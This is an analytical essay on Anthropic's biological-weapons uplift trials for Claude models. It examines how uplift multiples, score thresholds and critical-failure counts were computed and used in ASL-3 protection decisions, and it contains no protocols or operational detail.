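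If the control group had averaged 20 percent instead of 25, the Opus 4 multiple would have been 3.15. If it had averaged 30 percent, the multiple would have been 2.1. Lowering or raising the Opus 4 average by the same five points would change the multiple less, to 2.32 or 2.72. A single participant could shift the control average by five points, since in a group of nine, one person scoring 70 percent instead of 25 would raise the average from 25 to 30.

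Both Claude 4 multiples also use the same control group. If its members happened to be unusually weak, both multiples are too high, so the Sonnet 4 result is not an independent check on the Opus 4 result.

The difference in percentage points is less sensitive to the control average than the multiple is. If the control average were five points higher or lower, the difference would change by only five points. Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 points and Sonnet 4 raised it by 17. If "±" means the standard deviation, the 95 percent intervals are about 26 to 50 points for Opus 4 and 6 to 28 for Sonnet 4. The difference also distinguishes between cases with the same multiple. Rises from 5 to 10 percent and from 40 to 80 percent both have a multiple of 2, but the first plan has gained very little and might still be almost empty.

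The argument for using a ratio is that it resembles a calculation of risk. If a model doubled each attacker's chance of success and the number of attackers stayed the same, the expected number of successful attacks would double, whether the chance started at 1 percent or 10 percent. But nobody has shown that doubling a rubric score doubles the chance that a plan would work. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't solve this problem, because 20 points near the top of the scale may bring a plan much closer to working than 20 points near the bottom.

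Anthropic also refers to "raw uplift", which it does not define, when it sets its limits for the trial. Ho and Berg thought the most natural meaning would be the difference between the two scores, but suggested that Anthropic had probably divided that difference by the score of the group with the model. For Opus 4 this would be 38 / 63, or 0.60. If they are right, raw uplift always equals 1 − (1 / multiple), so it gives the same information as the multiple, and a low control score distorts it in the same way.

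The two Claude 4 models can be compared without using the control group. Participants with Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than those with Sonnet 4, with an interval of about 10 to 32 points if "±" is the standard deviation and about 4 to 38 if it is a 95 percent margin. The evidence that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4 is therefore stronger than the evidence for either model's exact uplift multiple, and it supports Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently.

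The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier, probably weaker snapshot, which probably made Sonnet 4 look somewhat less helpful than it was. With a control average of 25 percent, a Sonnet 4 average of 47 percent instead of 42 would have given a multiple of about 1.9×. A multiple of 2.8× would have required an average of 70 percent, which is higher than the Opus 4 group's. The older snapshot is unlikely to have hidden a gap of 28 points.

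### Multiples in later trials

Anthropic later ran separate trials in which PhD biologists wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task. These trials concerned the higher CBRN-4 threshold, so their scores are not comparable with the novices' scores. But they show how changing the control group's conditions affects an uplift multiple.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports an average score of 66.8 percent and an uplift multiple of 1.97× with that model, compared with 49.8 percent and 1.82× with Opus 4, and 40.3 percent and 1.32× with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the average score rose by about a third, but the multiple by only 8 percent.

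Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group also did better. Dividing each score by its multiple gives control averages of about 34 percent for the Opus 4.5 trial and 27 percent for the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic compared each group with the control group from its own trial, which was fair because otherwise the extra time would have counted as help from the model. But the multiple still depends on the trial's conditions, so a longer deadline can change it even when the model stays the same.

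The published averages have also shifted. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives the average for participants with Opus 4.5 as 61 percent instead of 66.8. If the control average stayed at 34 percent, the multiple would fall from 1.97× to about 1.8×, and the apparent improvement over Opus 4 would disappear. Participants with the newer Opus 4.6 averaged only 52 percent. They had three days instead of four, which Anthropic mentions as a possible reason for some of the differences.

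For the virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic set its benchmark as an average number of critical failures in the plans written with the model. Unlike an uplift multiple, that number does not depend on how well a control group performs. Anthropic also published the group sizes, which included 12 people with Mythos Preview and 6 with the internet alone. A multiple based on such a small control group would have been even less precise than those in the Claude 4 trial.

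## Where the 2.8× and 5× thresholds come from and what they mean

Anthropic judged the trials against both rubric scores and uplift multiples. In the February system card, Anthropic wrote that it had pre-registered (fixed in advance) an average score of 80 percent in the group with the model as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities. An average below 50 percent would suggest that several key steps were wrong. The multiples came from "further threat analysis" and referred to a "real-world" uplift trial. In May, Anthropic kept the multiples, dropped both rubric scores and added a figure for "raw uplift".

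| | Claude 3.7 round | Claude 4 round |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of ASL-3 capabilities | Average score of 80% | None given |
| Significant additional risk | Uplift of 5× or more | Uplift of 5× or more, or raw uplift of 0.8 or more |
| Several key steps wrong | Average score below 50% | None given |
| Acceptable risk | Uplift of 2.8× or less | Uplift of 2.8× or less |

Anthropic does not say what should follow from a multiple between 2.8× and 5×.

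### The threat analysis

Anthropic has not published the analysis behind the 2.8× and 5× thresholds. It says it is unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates "rely on a probabilistic model". The thresholds probably came from that modeling, since a figure as specific as 2.8 looks more like the output of a calculation than a number someone picked.

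Risk models of this kind usually multiply the number of people who attempt an attack by their chance of success and the harm each success would do. Suppose the expected harm without AI is 10 units a year. If an AI model made every attacker 2.8 times as likely to succeed, the expected harm would rise to 28 units, so a developer willing to accept at most 18 extra units would set its limit at 2.8×. If the expected harm without AI were 20 units, the same tolerance would give a limit of 1.9×. A limit like Anthropic's depends on how likely attacks already are and how much extra harm the company is willing to accept, and Anthropic has published neither figure. It also depends on whether the AI model would lead more people to attempt attacks. If twice as many people did, and each was 2.8 times as likely to succeed, the expected harm would be 5.6 times as high.

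The threat analysis concerned a trial that would measure whether people could succeed in the real world. Although written plans are a much weaker test, Anthropic adopted "a similar uplift threshold" for them, to be conservative when ruling out ASL-3. Anthropic seems to have reasoned that a model can improve a plan on paper more easily than it can help someone carry it out. If so, a model that stays below 2.8× on paper should also stay below it in practice.

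That would follow if rubric scores behaved like chances of success, but they may not. In the earlier example of a ten-step task, advice that raised a novice's chance at each step from 80 to 90 percent more than tripled the chance of completing them all. If a grader gave one point per correct step, the average score would rise only from 80 to 90 percent, a multiple of 1.1. A model giving that advice would score far below the 2.8× threshold even though it raised the chance of success by more than 2.8×. Scores can also overstate a model's effect, if one step is impossible for a novice in a laboratory however good the plan. Anthropic's choice is therefore conservative about the obstacles that a written test leaves out, but not necessarily about the difference between a score and a chance of success.

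### What the multiples require on a percentage scale

The Claude 4 control group averaged 25 percent. Against that score, the thresholds work out as follows:

- An uplift of 2.8× requires an average of 2.8 × 25, or 70 percent.
- An average of 80 percent is an uplift of 80 / 25, or 3.2×.
- An uplift of 5× requires an average of 5 × 25, or 125 percent.

If scores stop at 100 percent, the multiple could not have reached 5×, because it would have been 4× even if every participant with Claude had written a perfect plan. The same was true in the Claude 3.7 trials.

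| Trial | Control average | Average with Claude | Average needed for 2.8× | Average needed for 5× | Highest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, contractors | 24% | 50% | 67% | 120% | 4.2× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, employees | 27% | 57% | 76% | 135% | 3.7× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 70% | 125% | 4.0× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 70% | 125% | 4.0× |

Scores probably stop at 100 percent, though Anthropic does not say so. The highest individual score it mentions is 91 percent. For its later virology trial, Anthropic describes a 96-point rubric and refers to "a perfect-scoring protocol", so scores in that trial did have a maximum.

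A model can also stay under the multiples more easily when the control group scores higher. A 5× uplift is possible only if the control group averages 20 percent or less. If it averages more than about 36 percent, even 2.8× is out of reach, and a model would pass no matter how good the plans written with it were. The thresholds can conflict at lower control scores too. If the control group averaged 30 percent and the group with the model averaged 80 percent, the uplift would be 2.7×. Under the February criteria, that result would be both a sign of ASL-3 capabilities and an acceptable level of uplift. The employees' control group averaged 27 percent, less than two points below the level at which this conflict begins.

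A control group with better search engines or some biology training would therefore make the test more lenient. This fits poorly with a policy that measures danger against the resources available in 2023.

### Three readings of "raw uplift"

Anthropic gives the upper threshold as "total uplift ≥ 5× (or raw uplift ≥ 0.8)" but defines neither term. "Total" probably means over the whole task, since Anthropic also writes of the total uplift a model can provide "in a given task". "Raw" is harder to interpret, and the table compares three possible meanings using the control average of 25 percent.

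| Possible meaning of raw uplift | Average needed to reach 0.8 | Value for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The average score with the model | 80% | 0.63 |
| The average with the model minus the control average | 105% | 0.38 |
| That difference divided by the average with the model | 125% | 0.60 |

The simple difference would also be a target that nobody could reach. The last formula, which Ho and Berg suggested Anthropic had used, equals 1 − (1 / multiple), so it reaches 0.8 exactly when the multiple reaches 5×.

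This exact match is good evidence for Ho and Berg's suggestion because it explains why Anthropic put the second figure in parentheses after the first. The formula also suits a risk analysis, since epidemiologists use it to estimate what share of the cases among people exposed to a hazard would not have happened without the exposure. Applied to real attacks, 0.8 would mean that four out of five successful attackers who used the model would have failed without it. The same formula turns the 2.8× limit into 0.64. If that limit described real attacks, the risk would count as acceptable even if the model were responsible for almost two thirds of its users' successes. That could be reasonable if successes were extremely rare without the model, but again, only the unpublished analysis could show whether they are.

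The average score is also a possible meaning. It would match the 80 percent that Anthropic pre-registered for Claude 3.7, and a chart caption in the May card calls the average scores "raw scores". On this reading the upper threshold was achievable, and Opus 4 missed it by 17 points. However, calling a score "uplift" would be odd when it involves no comparison with the control group. This reading would also make the 5× figure redundant, because with any control average above 16 percent, a group would reach 80 percent before 5×. Ho and Berg's reading is more likely, but Anthropic did not define the term.

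### The critics' case and how far it succeeds

Ho and Berg objected that readers can't tell where the thresholds came from, and that the 5× threshold appeared to require a score of 125 percent. They could raise these objections partly because Anthropic had published its thresholds. They also noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear risk thresholds for any of their biological evaluations.

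Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyzes AI companies' safety claims, called both the uplift trial's thresholds and Anthropic's threshold for its 33 questions on biological weapons "absurd". Stein-Perlman complained more broadly that Anthropic lists thresholds without explaining what most of them mean or which tests its conclusions depend on, and added that Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

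The upper threshold can reasonably be defended. Anthropic derived 5× for a trial measuring real success, where the starting rate would be very low and a fivefold rise, say from 1 to 5 percent, would be possible. Its actual decisions never required that figure, because they depended on whether it could rule the capability out, and the threshold for that was 2.8×. Participants could reach 2.8×, and those with Opus 4 came within 7 points of it. An upper threshold that nobody can reach prevents the trial from ruling a capability in, but it doesn't cause the company to rule one out by mistake.

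This answers the objection about 125 percent, but it is a weaker defense of the thresholds as a whole because it relies entirely on 2.8×, which Anthropic has not explained either. If the multiples were never meant as a scale for this test, then neither was 2.8×. Anthropic also presented 5× as a threshold for the trial in both system cards without mentioning that the results could not reach it. A reader who saw 2.53× beside 5× might conclude that Opus 4 was only halfway to serious risk, even though its users had scored 63 percent out of a possible 100.

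For Claude 3.7, Anthropic describes only the 80 percent average as pre-registered. It says the multiples came from further analysis but doesn't say whether it adopted them before or after seeing the scores, so outsiders can't rule out that the results influenced the choice. This is less of a concern for Claude 4 because the same multiples had been public since February, although Deloitte changed the rubric, which altered what a given multiple meant.

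In September 2025, Anthropic made a more modest claim for the trials, writing that they demonstrate the "underlying plausibility" of a model giving a malicious non-expert better help than the internet does. The trials can support that claim without any threshold. The thresholds matter when Anthropic uses a result to conclude that a model is safe enough for weaker protections, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

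### How the results compared with the thresholds

The two Claude 3.7 groups averaged 50 and 57 percent, so neither was below 50 percent or close to 80. For the long virology task, which the model did by itself, Anthropic stated that a score between 50 and 80 percent called for "additional evaluation". By that rule, both trial results would have been inconclusive. Anthropic instead pointed out that the multiple of about 2.1× was below the threshold from its threat modeling, and it judged the model "sufficiently far away" from ASL-3 capabilities overall. Using the multiple thus made an ambiguous score look like a pass. Anthropic also relied on the critical failures in the plans and on Deloitte's own conversations with the model, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made serious errors.

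Anthropic applied the same limit much more strictly to Opus 4. The model's result of 2.53× was within the range that "would keep risk at acceptable levels", but Anthropic found it "sufficiently close" to the limit that ASL-3 could not be ruled out. This was sensible, since the trial was small and the true multiple could easily have been above 2.8×. A model therefore had to be below the limit by some margin to pass. Anthropic has not said how large the margin should be, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed at 75 percent of the limit and Opus 4 did not pass at 90 percent.

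The rubric scores that Anthropic dropped would have matched its May decisions better than the multiples did. Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and a score below 50 percent would have counted as evidence of several wrong steps. Opus 4's 63 percent was in the inconclusive range. Both models' multiples were on the acceptable side of 2.8×, so Anthropic had to use its own judgment to separate them.

### Thresholds in the later trials

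Anthropic later chose thresholds that participants could reach. For the expert virology trial with Claude Opus 4.5, it pre-registered two signals of increasing capability: an uplift above 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The uplift was 1.97×, just short of the first threshold, and the average of 5.8 critical failures missed the second. Anthropic called both thresholds "highly conservative" because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and said it might revise them.

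In April 2026, Anthropic decided that a result for Claude Mythos Preview would be notable only if participants using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. It gave the reason that the task involved a known, published protocol. Participants averaged 4.3, which missed the new benchmark but would have met the previous one of 4.5, if the two counts are comparable. The trial's purpose had also changed. Earlier trials looked for capabilities at the CBRN-4 threshold, while this one assessed help with known biological weapons, a risk Mythos Preview already had safeguards against.

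## Critical errors in every plan

No plan in either round was free of critical failures, however high its score.

In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that no participant, even with the model, "came up with a convincing plan without critical failures". That includes the Anthropic employee who scored 91 percent with Claude. Anthropic said that even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world, and concluded that the total uplift the model could provide was "still limited".

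For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic reported that "all participants hit critical failures". This is slightly stronger than the February wording, which, read literally, allows for a plan that had no critical failure but was unconvincing for another reason, such as being too vague to contain a definite mistake.

In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that participants with access to the Claude 4 models produced plans with "substantially fewer critical failures" than the control group. It gave the counts only in a chart. The phrase could describe a fall from ten failures to five or from three to one, but the second would leave the plans much closer to working.

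Deloitte's specialists also found critical errors when they questioned the models directly. Some thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet made too many to succeed in a complete scenario, while others pointed to notable improvements in parts of its knowledge. In February, Anthropic wrote that the errors "would have prevented real-world success". In May, it wrote that the errors of both Claude 4 models would have prevented success "for many actors", a qualification which implies that some attackers might have succeeded despite them.

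### How a plan can score 91 percent and still fail

A plan can score high and still fail, because it works only if every essential step is right. If a plan has ten essential, independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, a grader who gives equal credit for each step will award 90 percent on average. But the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so roughly two out of three such plans would fail.

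At lower scores, the chance of a flawless plan is close to zero. The table applies the same calculation to some of the average scores in the trials.

| Average score | Group with that average | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Claude 4 control group | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 42% | Claude Sonnet 4 | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 50% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, contractors | about 1 in 1,000 |
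| 63% | Claude Opus 4 | about 1 in 100 |
| 90% | None | about 1 in 3 |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of anyone's chance of making a weapon. They show that critical failures in every plan were to be expected at the scores participants achieved, and that an uplift multiple reveals little about success. In this example, raising the score from 25 to 63 percent multiplies it by 2.5 and the chance of a flawless plan by about 10,000, yet 99 plans in 100 would still fail.

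Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and this can change the result in either direction. If every participant gets the same nine of ten steps right and the tenth wrong, the average score is 90 percent and nobody succeeds. If nine of ten participants write perfect plans and the last gets every step wrong, the average is again 90 percent, but 90 percent of participants succeed. An average of 63 percent is compatible with any success rate from 0 to 63 percent. The rubric may also give points for inessential details, so a plan might lose many points and still work.

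It is hard to know how close the 91 percent plan came to working. Anthropic refers to critical "mistakes" in this plan, the highest-scoring one, which suggests that it had more than one. The score alone could also result from a single mistake on a rubric of eleven equal points (10/11 is 91 percent), in which case correcting that mistake would complete the plan. The score doesn't show whether the mistakes were slips that a careful second reading would catch or misunderstandings that ran through the whole plan.

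### How much nine failures can prove

No participant succeeded, but the group was so small that the true success rate could still be fairly high. Suppose that nine people used Opus 4, and that each had the same unknown chance, p, of writing a plan without critical failures. The chance that all nine would fail is (1 − p)^9, which equals 5 percent when p is about 28 percent. The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

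If the true rate of flawless plans were 10 percent, a trial with nine people would still produce none about 39 percent of the time. A 10 percent rate would be alarming for a weapon that could cause a pandemic. Pooling the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups, about 18 people, lowers the upper limit on the rate to 15 percent, but includes users of a weaker model. Anthropic would need about 300 plans, none of them flawless, to bring the limit down to 1 percent.

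The number of critical failures in each plan, which the system card shows in a chart, is more informative than its statement that every plan failed. If the plans written with Opus 4 had eight critical failures each, the chance of a flawless plan was probably remote, and 28 percent is much too high. If most had only one or two, the next participant might well have avoided them all.

Anthropic also does not report how specialists would have done on the same task. If experienced biologists working for two days would each have made at least one critical error too, a failed plan would be weak evidence that the model was unhelpful. The failure might be due mainly to a short deadline or strict grading.

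### Whether an attacker could repair the errors

A critical failure stops a plan only until the attacker removes it. In the year that the RSP allows, an attacker could ask the model to check every step, start again with a different approach, or learn from a failed attempt.

The value of the extra time depends on whether the attacker can notice the errors. Suppose a plan has five critical errors, and each month its writer has a 20 percent chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that all five are fixed after a year is about 70 percent. If the monthly chance is only 2 percent, the chance of fixing all five within a year is about 1 in 2,000. The plan and its score on the second day are the same in both cases.

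Another of Anthropic's tests suggests how much the ability to spot errors would help. SecureBio wrote questions on unusual ways of engineering harmless biological agents, and Anthropic had the Claude 4 models answer each one many times. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic treated the average as the more faithful measure because an adversary could not tell which answers were correct. Someone who could tell would have gotten much better answers from the same model, although some of the gain from 30 attempts is luck.

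Later tests with Claude Mythos Preview, the 2026 model, support this finding. More than a dozen experts tried to develop plans for catastrophic attacks with it. Anthropic reported that most could work with the model toward a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps, but that closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. The experts found the model most helpful on subjects the user knew least about, though one warned that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to recognize errors outside one's own field.

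The experts found that the model often elaborated on a user's mistaken assumptions instead of challenging them, and that it stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps. A novice who asks such a model to check a plan may get a longer plan with the same errors. Anthropic reported that a specialist had similarly found that Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than its predecessors "when interrogated by an expert user", but the CBRN-3 threshold concerns users who are not experts.

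The errors were probably real obstacles for the people Anthropic was worried about, but persistence could sometimes overcome them. They also depended on the models, since a later model that generated better questions for its users would help a novice find mistakes even without more biological knowledge.

A plan with no errors on paper could still fail in practice, and Anthropic stresses that this is true even of a laboratory protocol with a perfect score. The trials did not measure this risk or the effect of spending months revising a plan. The second gap matters more for ruling out danger, because months of revision could make a failed plan workable even if the model did not improve.

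Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 even though every plan written with that model contained critical errors, so it did not treat the errors as decisive.

### Counting failures in the virology trials

In the later virology trials with PhD-level biologists, Anthropic began reporting the number of critical failures and made it one of its main measures. Participants had to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is hard to work with. Deloitte designed the trial and rubric. For the Mythos Preview round, Anthropic describes 18 critical-failure "gates", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

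The table combines results from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The last column is calculated from the failure counts.

| Model | Protocols | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unpublished | Unpublished | 9.6 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Unpublished | 2 | 8.4 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 (first reported as 5.8) | 69% |
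| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | 63% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | 76% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, working by itself | 5 | Not applicable | 4.0 | 78% |

The number of critical errors fell by more than half between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, though not steadily. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, but the last three human groups all had 16 hours of working time. With ten people in each group, chance could also explain a difference of one error.

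These results also show that scores and critical failures don't always change together. Participants with Opus 4.6 scored only about 2 points higher than those with Opus 4, but averaged nearly two fewer critical failures. When Anthropic revised its Opus 4.5 results, the average score dropped by about 6 points, while the average number of critical failures fell only from 5.8 to 5.6.

No participant using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview protocols were better on average than those written with Opus 4.6, but claims a statistically significant improvement only over the control group.

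Anthropic's text does not give the average for the six people in that control group, but *claude mythos preview*, a wiki page on the model, gives 11.6 critical failures. This figure is approximate at best, since the same page gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 instead of 6.6. If it is about right, trained biologists with access to Mythos Preview made on average seven fewer critical errors than the twelve or so made without it. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, gives average scores of 27 percent for the control group and 68 percent for the protocols Mythos Preview wrote by itself.

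In five runs without a human, the model worked as an agent with a wider set of tools and averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. Its protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human group's. Five runs is a small sample, but it gives no sign that a PhD in biology helped people remove the errors that the model left. A novice who asked the model for a protocol might therefore have received one of similar quality. This weakens the reassurance that a user's lack of expertise would limit what the model could produce, at least for the written part of a task with a published solution.

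The number of failures per plan also varied little. At least ten of the twelve people with Mythos Preview had four or more, and since the average was 4.3, most must have had exactly four or five. The five agent runs had between three and five each. The samples are small, but this pattern would make sense if nearly every plan failed at the same few steps. In that case, the count might not fall gradually, because a model that learned to handle those steps could go from four failures to none in a single generation.

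### The change in the failure threshold

In the Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026, Anthropic lowered its failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8, which made the signal harder to trigger. Anthropic said it chose the new number after further analysis and consultation with experts because it better represents the bottlenecks people face when they try to carry out a complex protocol.

If all 18 gates were independent and equally hard, an average of 4.5 failures would mean a 75 percent chance of passing each gate, and an average of 1.8 would mean a 90 percent chance. The chance of a protocol with no critical failures would then rise from about 1 in 180 (0.75^18) to about 1 in 7 (0.9^18).

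The original threshold would therefore have given a warning while complete protocols were still very rare. The new one would be crossed only once they were fairly common among trained users, which makes it less suitable as an early warning. The new threshold is still defensible if, as Anthropic expects, practical difficulties would stop most people who had a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 fell below both thresholds, so the change did not affect its result.

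### Why the later counts do not extend the 2025 results

These counts are not directly comparable with the results of the 2025 acquisition trials, in which novices planned the whole route to a weapon. The trained biologists worked on a single stage, with a fixed goal and a known, published solution. The two tasks also had different rubrics, and Anthropic does not state how many failures were possible in the acquisition plans, which makes their failure counts hard to interpret.

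Comparing scores directly between the two kinds of trial would be misleading. Novices who used Opus 4 to write acquisition plans averaged 63 percent, while PhD-level biologists who used it to write virology protocols averaged 50 percent, although the novices were surely not better biologists.

In the later trials, critical errors persisted through several generations of models, even when the users had relevant training, though the number of errors fell. Both findings are consistent with the 2025 results, but they don't establish how many critical failures a novice with a 2026 model would leave in an acquisition plan.

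### Plans for new kinds of threat

Anthropic also ran written trials on tasks without a published solution. In the first, which it reported with Opus 4.6, twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to describe new biological workflows. Some had Claude and the others had only the internet. Anthropic decided in advance that a result would be worrying only if the groups differed significantly and some participants succeeded completely. This avoided relying on an average, which could rise while every plan still failed.

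Participants with the model scored about twice as high as the control group and produced more of the high-scoring reports. But the expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. As in 2025, scores clearly rose, but no plan was a complete success. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly.

In the second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic biological threat. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders found that the model had substantially improved it and that someone could credibly carry it out, and if the result stood out from those of earlier models. In a small trial, this test is more cautious than an average because one strong participant can trigger it. No plan met this standard. Even the best had technical gaps, and in some cases the model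 built on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

Anthropic contrasts these plans with those of experts, who could consistently produce "largely feasible" scenarios. The 2025 trials lacked this kind of comparison. It shows that the task was possible and that the graders would approve good work, so the failures are evidence about what the participants and the model lacked. However, "largely feasible" is a lower standard than having no critical failures, and ten failed plans are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent.

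### Models released without a new trial

Anthropic does not repeat these trials for every model. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it ran only automated biological tests. It did not run uplift trials or expert questioning because the model did not exceed the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model it had already assessed. Anthropic already treated Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known weapons and applied ASL-3 protections, so a new failure count was unlikely to change those protections.

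That is a reasonable way to use a limited budget, since human trials are slow and expensive. But the same system card contains an example of what automated tests can miss. Opus 5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5 on most of the automated tests. Anthropic then gave both models a long, harmless project. They had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts. In one it dropped part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs, and in the other it delivered nothing.

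Opus 5 had got stuck repeatedly checking its own work. Here the model looked less capable on the whole-task test than on the shorter tests, and Anthropic used the whole-task result as evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker of the two in biology. The experiment was small and involved no human users. A person working with Opus 5 might have noticed that it was stuck and told it to move on, but only a trial with people could measure that.

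## From the results to the ASL-3 protections

Soon after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next leading model, regardless of the next trial's results. The Claude 4 results gave the company a reason to keep those protections for Claude Opus 4 and helped it justify weaker ones for Claude Sonnet 4.

### The order of events

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests each new model and writes a capability report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team then critiques. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic writes that the first results showed "complex patterns", so the teams repeated this process several times. To be cautious, they reported the highest score that any snapshot of the model had achieved on each test. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

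Anthropic kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2, but scores had risen in every area, so it sped up its work on automated filters. Anthropic says it committed its next leading model to ASL-3 early because it wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory and expected the first version to need improvement. Before releasing Opus 4, it put the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for testing and offered outside researchers rewards for breaking them.

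In May, Anthropic judged that the trial could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, but that Sonnet 4 did not meet the threshold. Given the earlier decision, a reassuring result for Opus 4 might have changed nothing at release, but a worrying result for Sonnet 4 would have immediately obliged Anthropic, under the RSP, to give that model the stronger protections too.

### What the other tests found

The acquisition trial was one of seven biological tests relevant to the CBRN-3 threshold for the Claude 4 models. The table compares the Claude 4 results with those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

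| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable | 1.53× (regraded) | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Questioning by specialists | No fixed bar | No need for ASL-3 | Substantially more risk in some areas | Too little improvement to increase harm |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 69.7% (one task, February) | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
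| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | 27 of 33 | 17 or 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Laboratory skills questions | Human level on all four parts | Slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human level on three | Close to human level |
| Screening test | Meet both conditions at once | Not reported in February | Failed | Failed |

For the second test, Deloitte's specialists spent three days questioning the models, with and without safeguards, and wrote a report instead of giving a score. This format let them follow up on weak answers, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. But the result depends heavily on the specialists' judgment, and Anthropic does not say whether they knew which model they were talking to.

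In the long virology tasks, the model works through many subtasks by itself. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on the first task, above the level Anthropic had set for ruling the capability *in*. Anthropic wrote that the scores increased its concern, but did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

The scoring gives some reason for that restraint. The 83 percent is a "max of 5" score, apparently the best of five attempts. The 72 percent is a "pass@5" score, which usually means the share of subtasks that a model solves at least once in five tries. If every subtask is equally hard and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 22 percent of its attempts will solve about 71 percent of subtasks at least once in five tries (1 − 0.78^5). Opus 4 could therefore have scored 72 percent while failing more than three quarters of its individual attempts. Neither kind of score shows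 the consistent performance that a rule-in result is supposed to show.

The February and May scores also cannot be compared directly. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these tasks, yet both of Sonnet 4's scores are lower than the 69.7 percent in the February system card, so Anthropic must have changed the tasks or the scoring in between.

The shorter tests showed little about how the models differed. All three models beat the average expert on the virology questions, and Sonnet 4 scored below its predecessor. Anthropic considers that test saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to show whether they are safe. On the 33 questions about biological weapons, both Claude 4 models beat the experts on 17, far short of the required 27. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on this test is 18 in the May card and 17 in the February card, a trivial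 difference that is consistent with Anthropic's warning that hand grading makes the scores unreliable.

The laboratory skills questions come from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice tests. Opus 4 reached human level on three of the four parts that Anthropic used but did much worse than people at interpreting figures. The screening test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A model must produce a design that would both work and pass the checks. Each model could meet one condition, but none met both at once.

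To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4. The evidence for this was more reassuring. On questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model scored clearly below the threshold for ruling out the capability. An outside expert who questioned Opus 4 over two days found it about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards.

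### Which results carried the decision

Anthropic does not rank these results, and its summaries emphasize different ones. When it explains the release decision, Anthropic lists Opus 4's stronger performance on "virus acquisition tasks", more concerning behavior when specialists questioned it, and better use of tools. Anthropic does not mention the trial with human participants there, unless "virus acquisition tasks" includes it. But when it describes that trial, Anthropic links the result directly to its inability to rule out ASL-3. It makes no such link for any other single test.

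The two Claude 4 models received different protections, so the tests that separated them are the most likely to have mattered. The acquisition trial, the questioning by specialists and the long virology tasks clearly separated them. The models tied on the 33 weapons questions, and both passed the virology questions and failed the screening test. The decision seems to have depended on the tests closest to a whole task, which supports the argument for running such tests. If Anthropic had relied on component tests, it would have had much less reason to treat the models differently.

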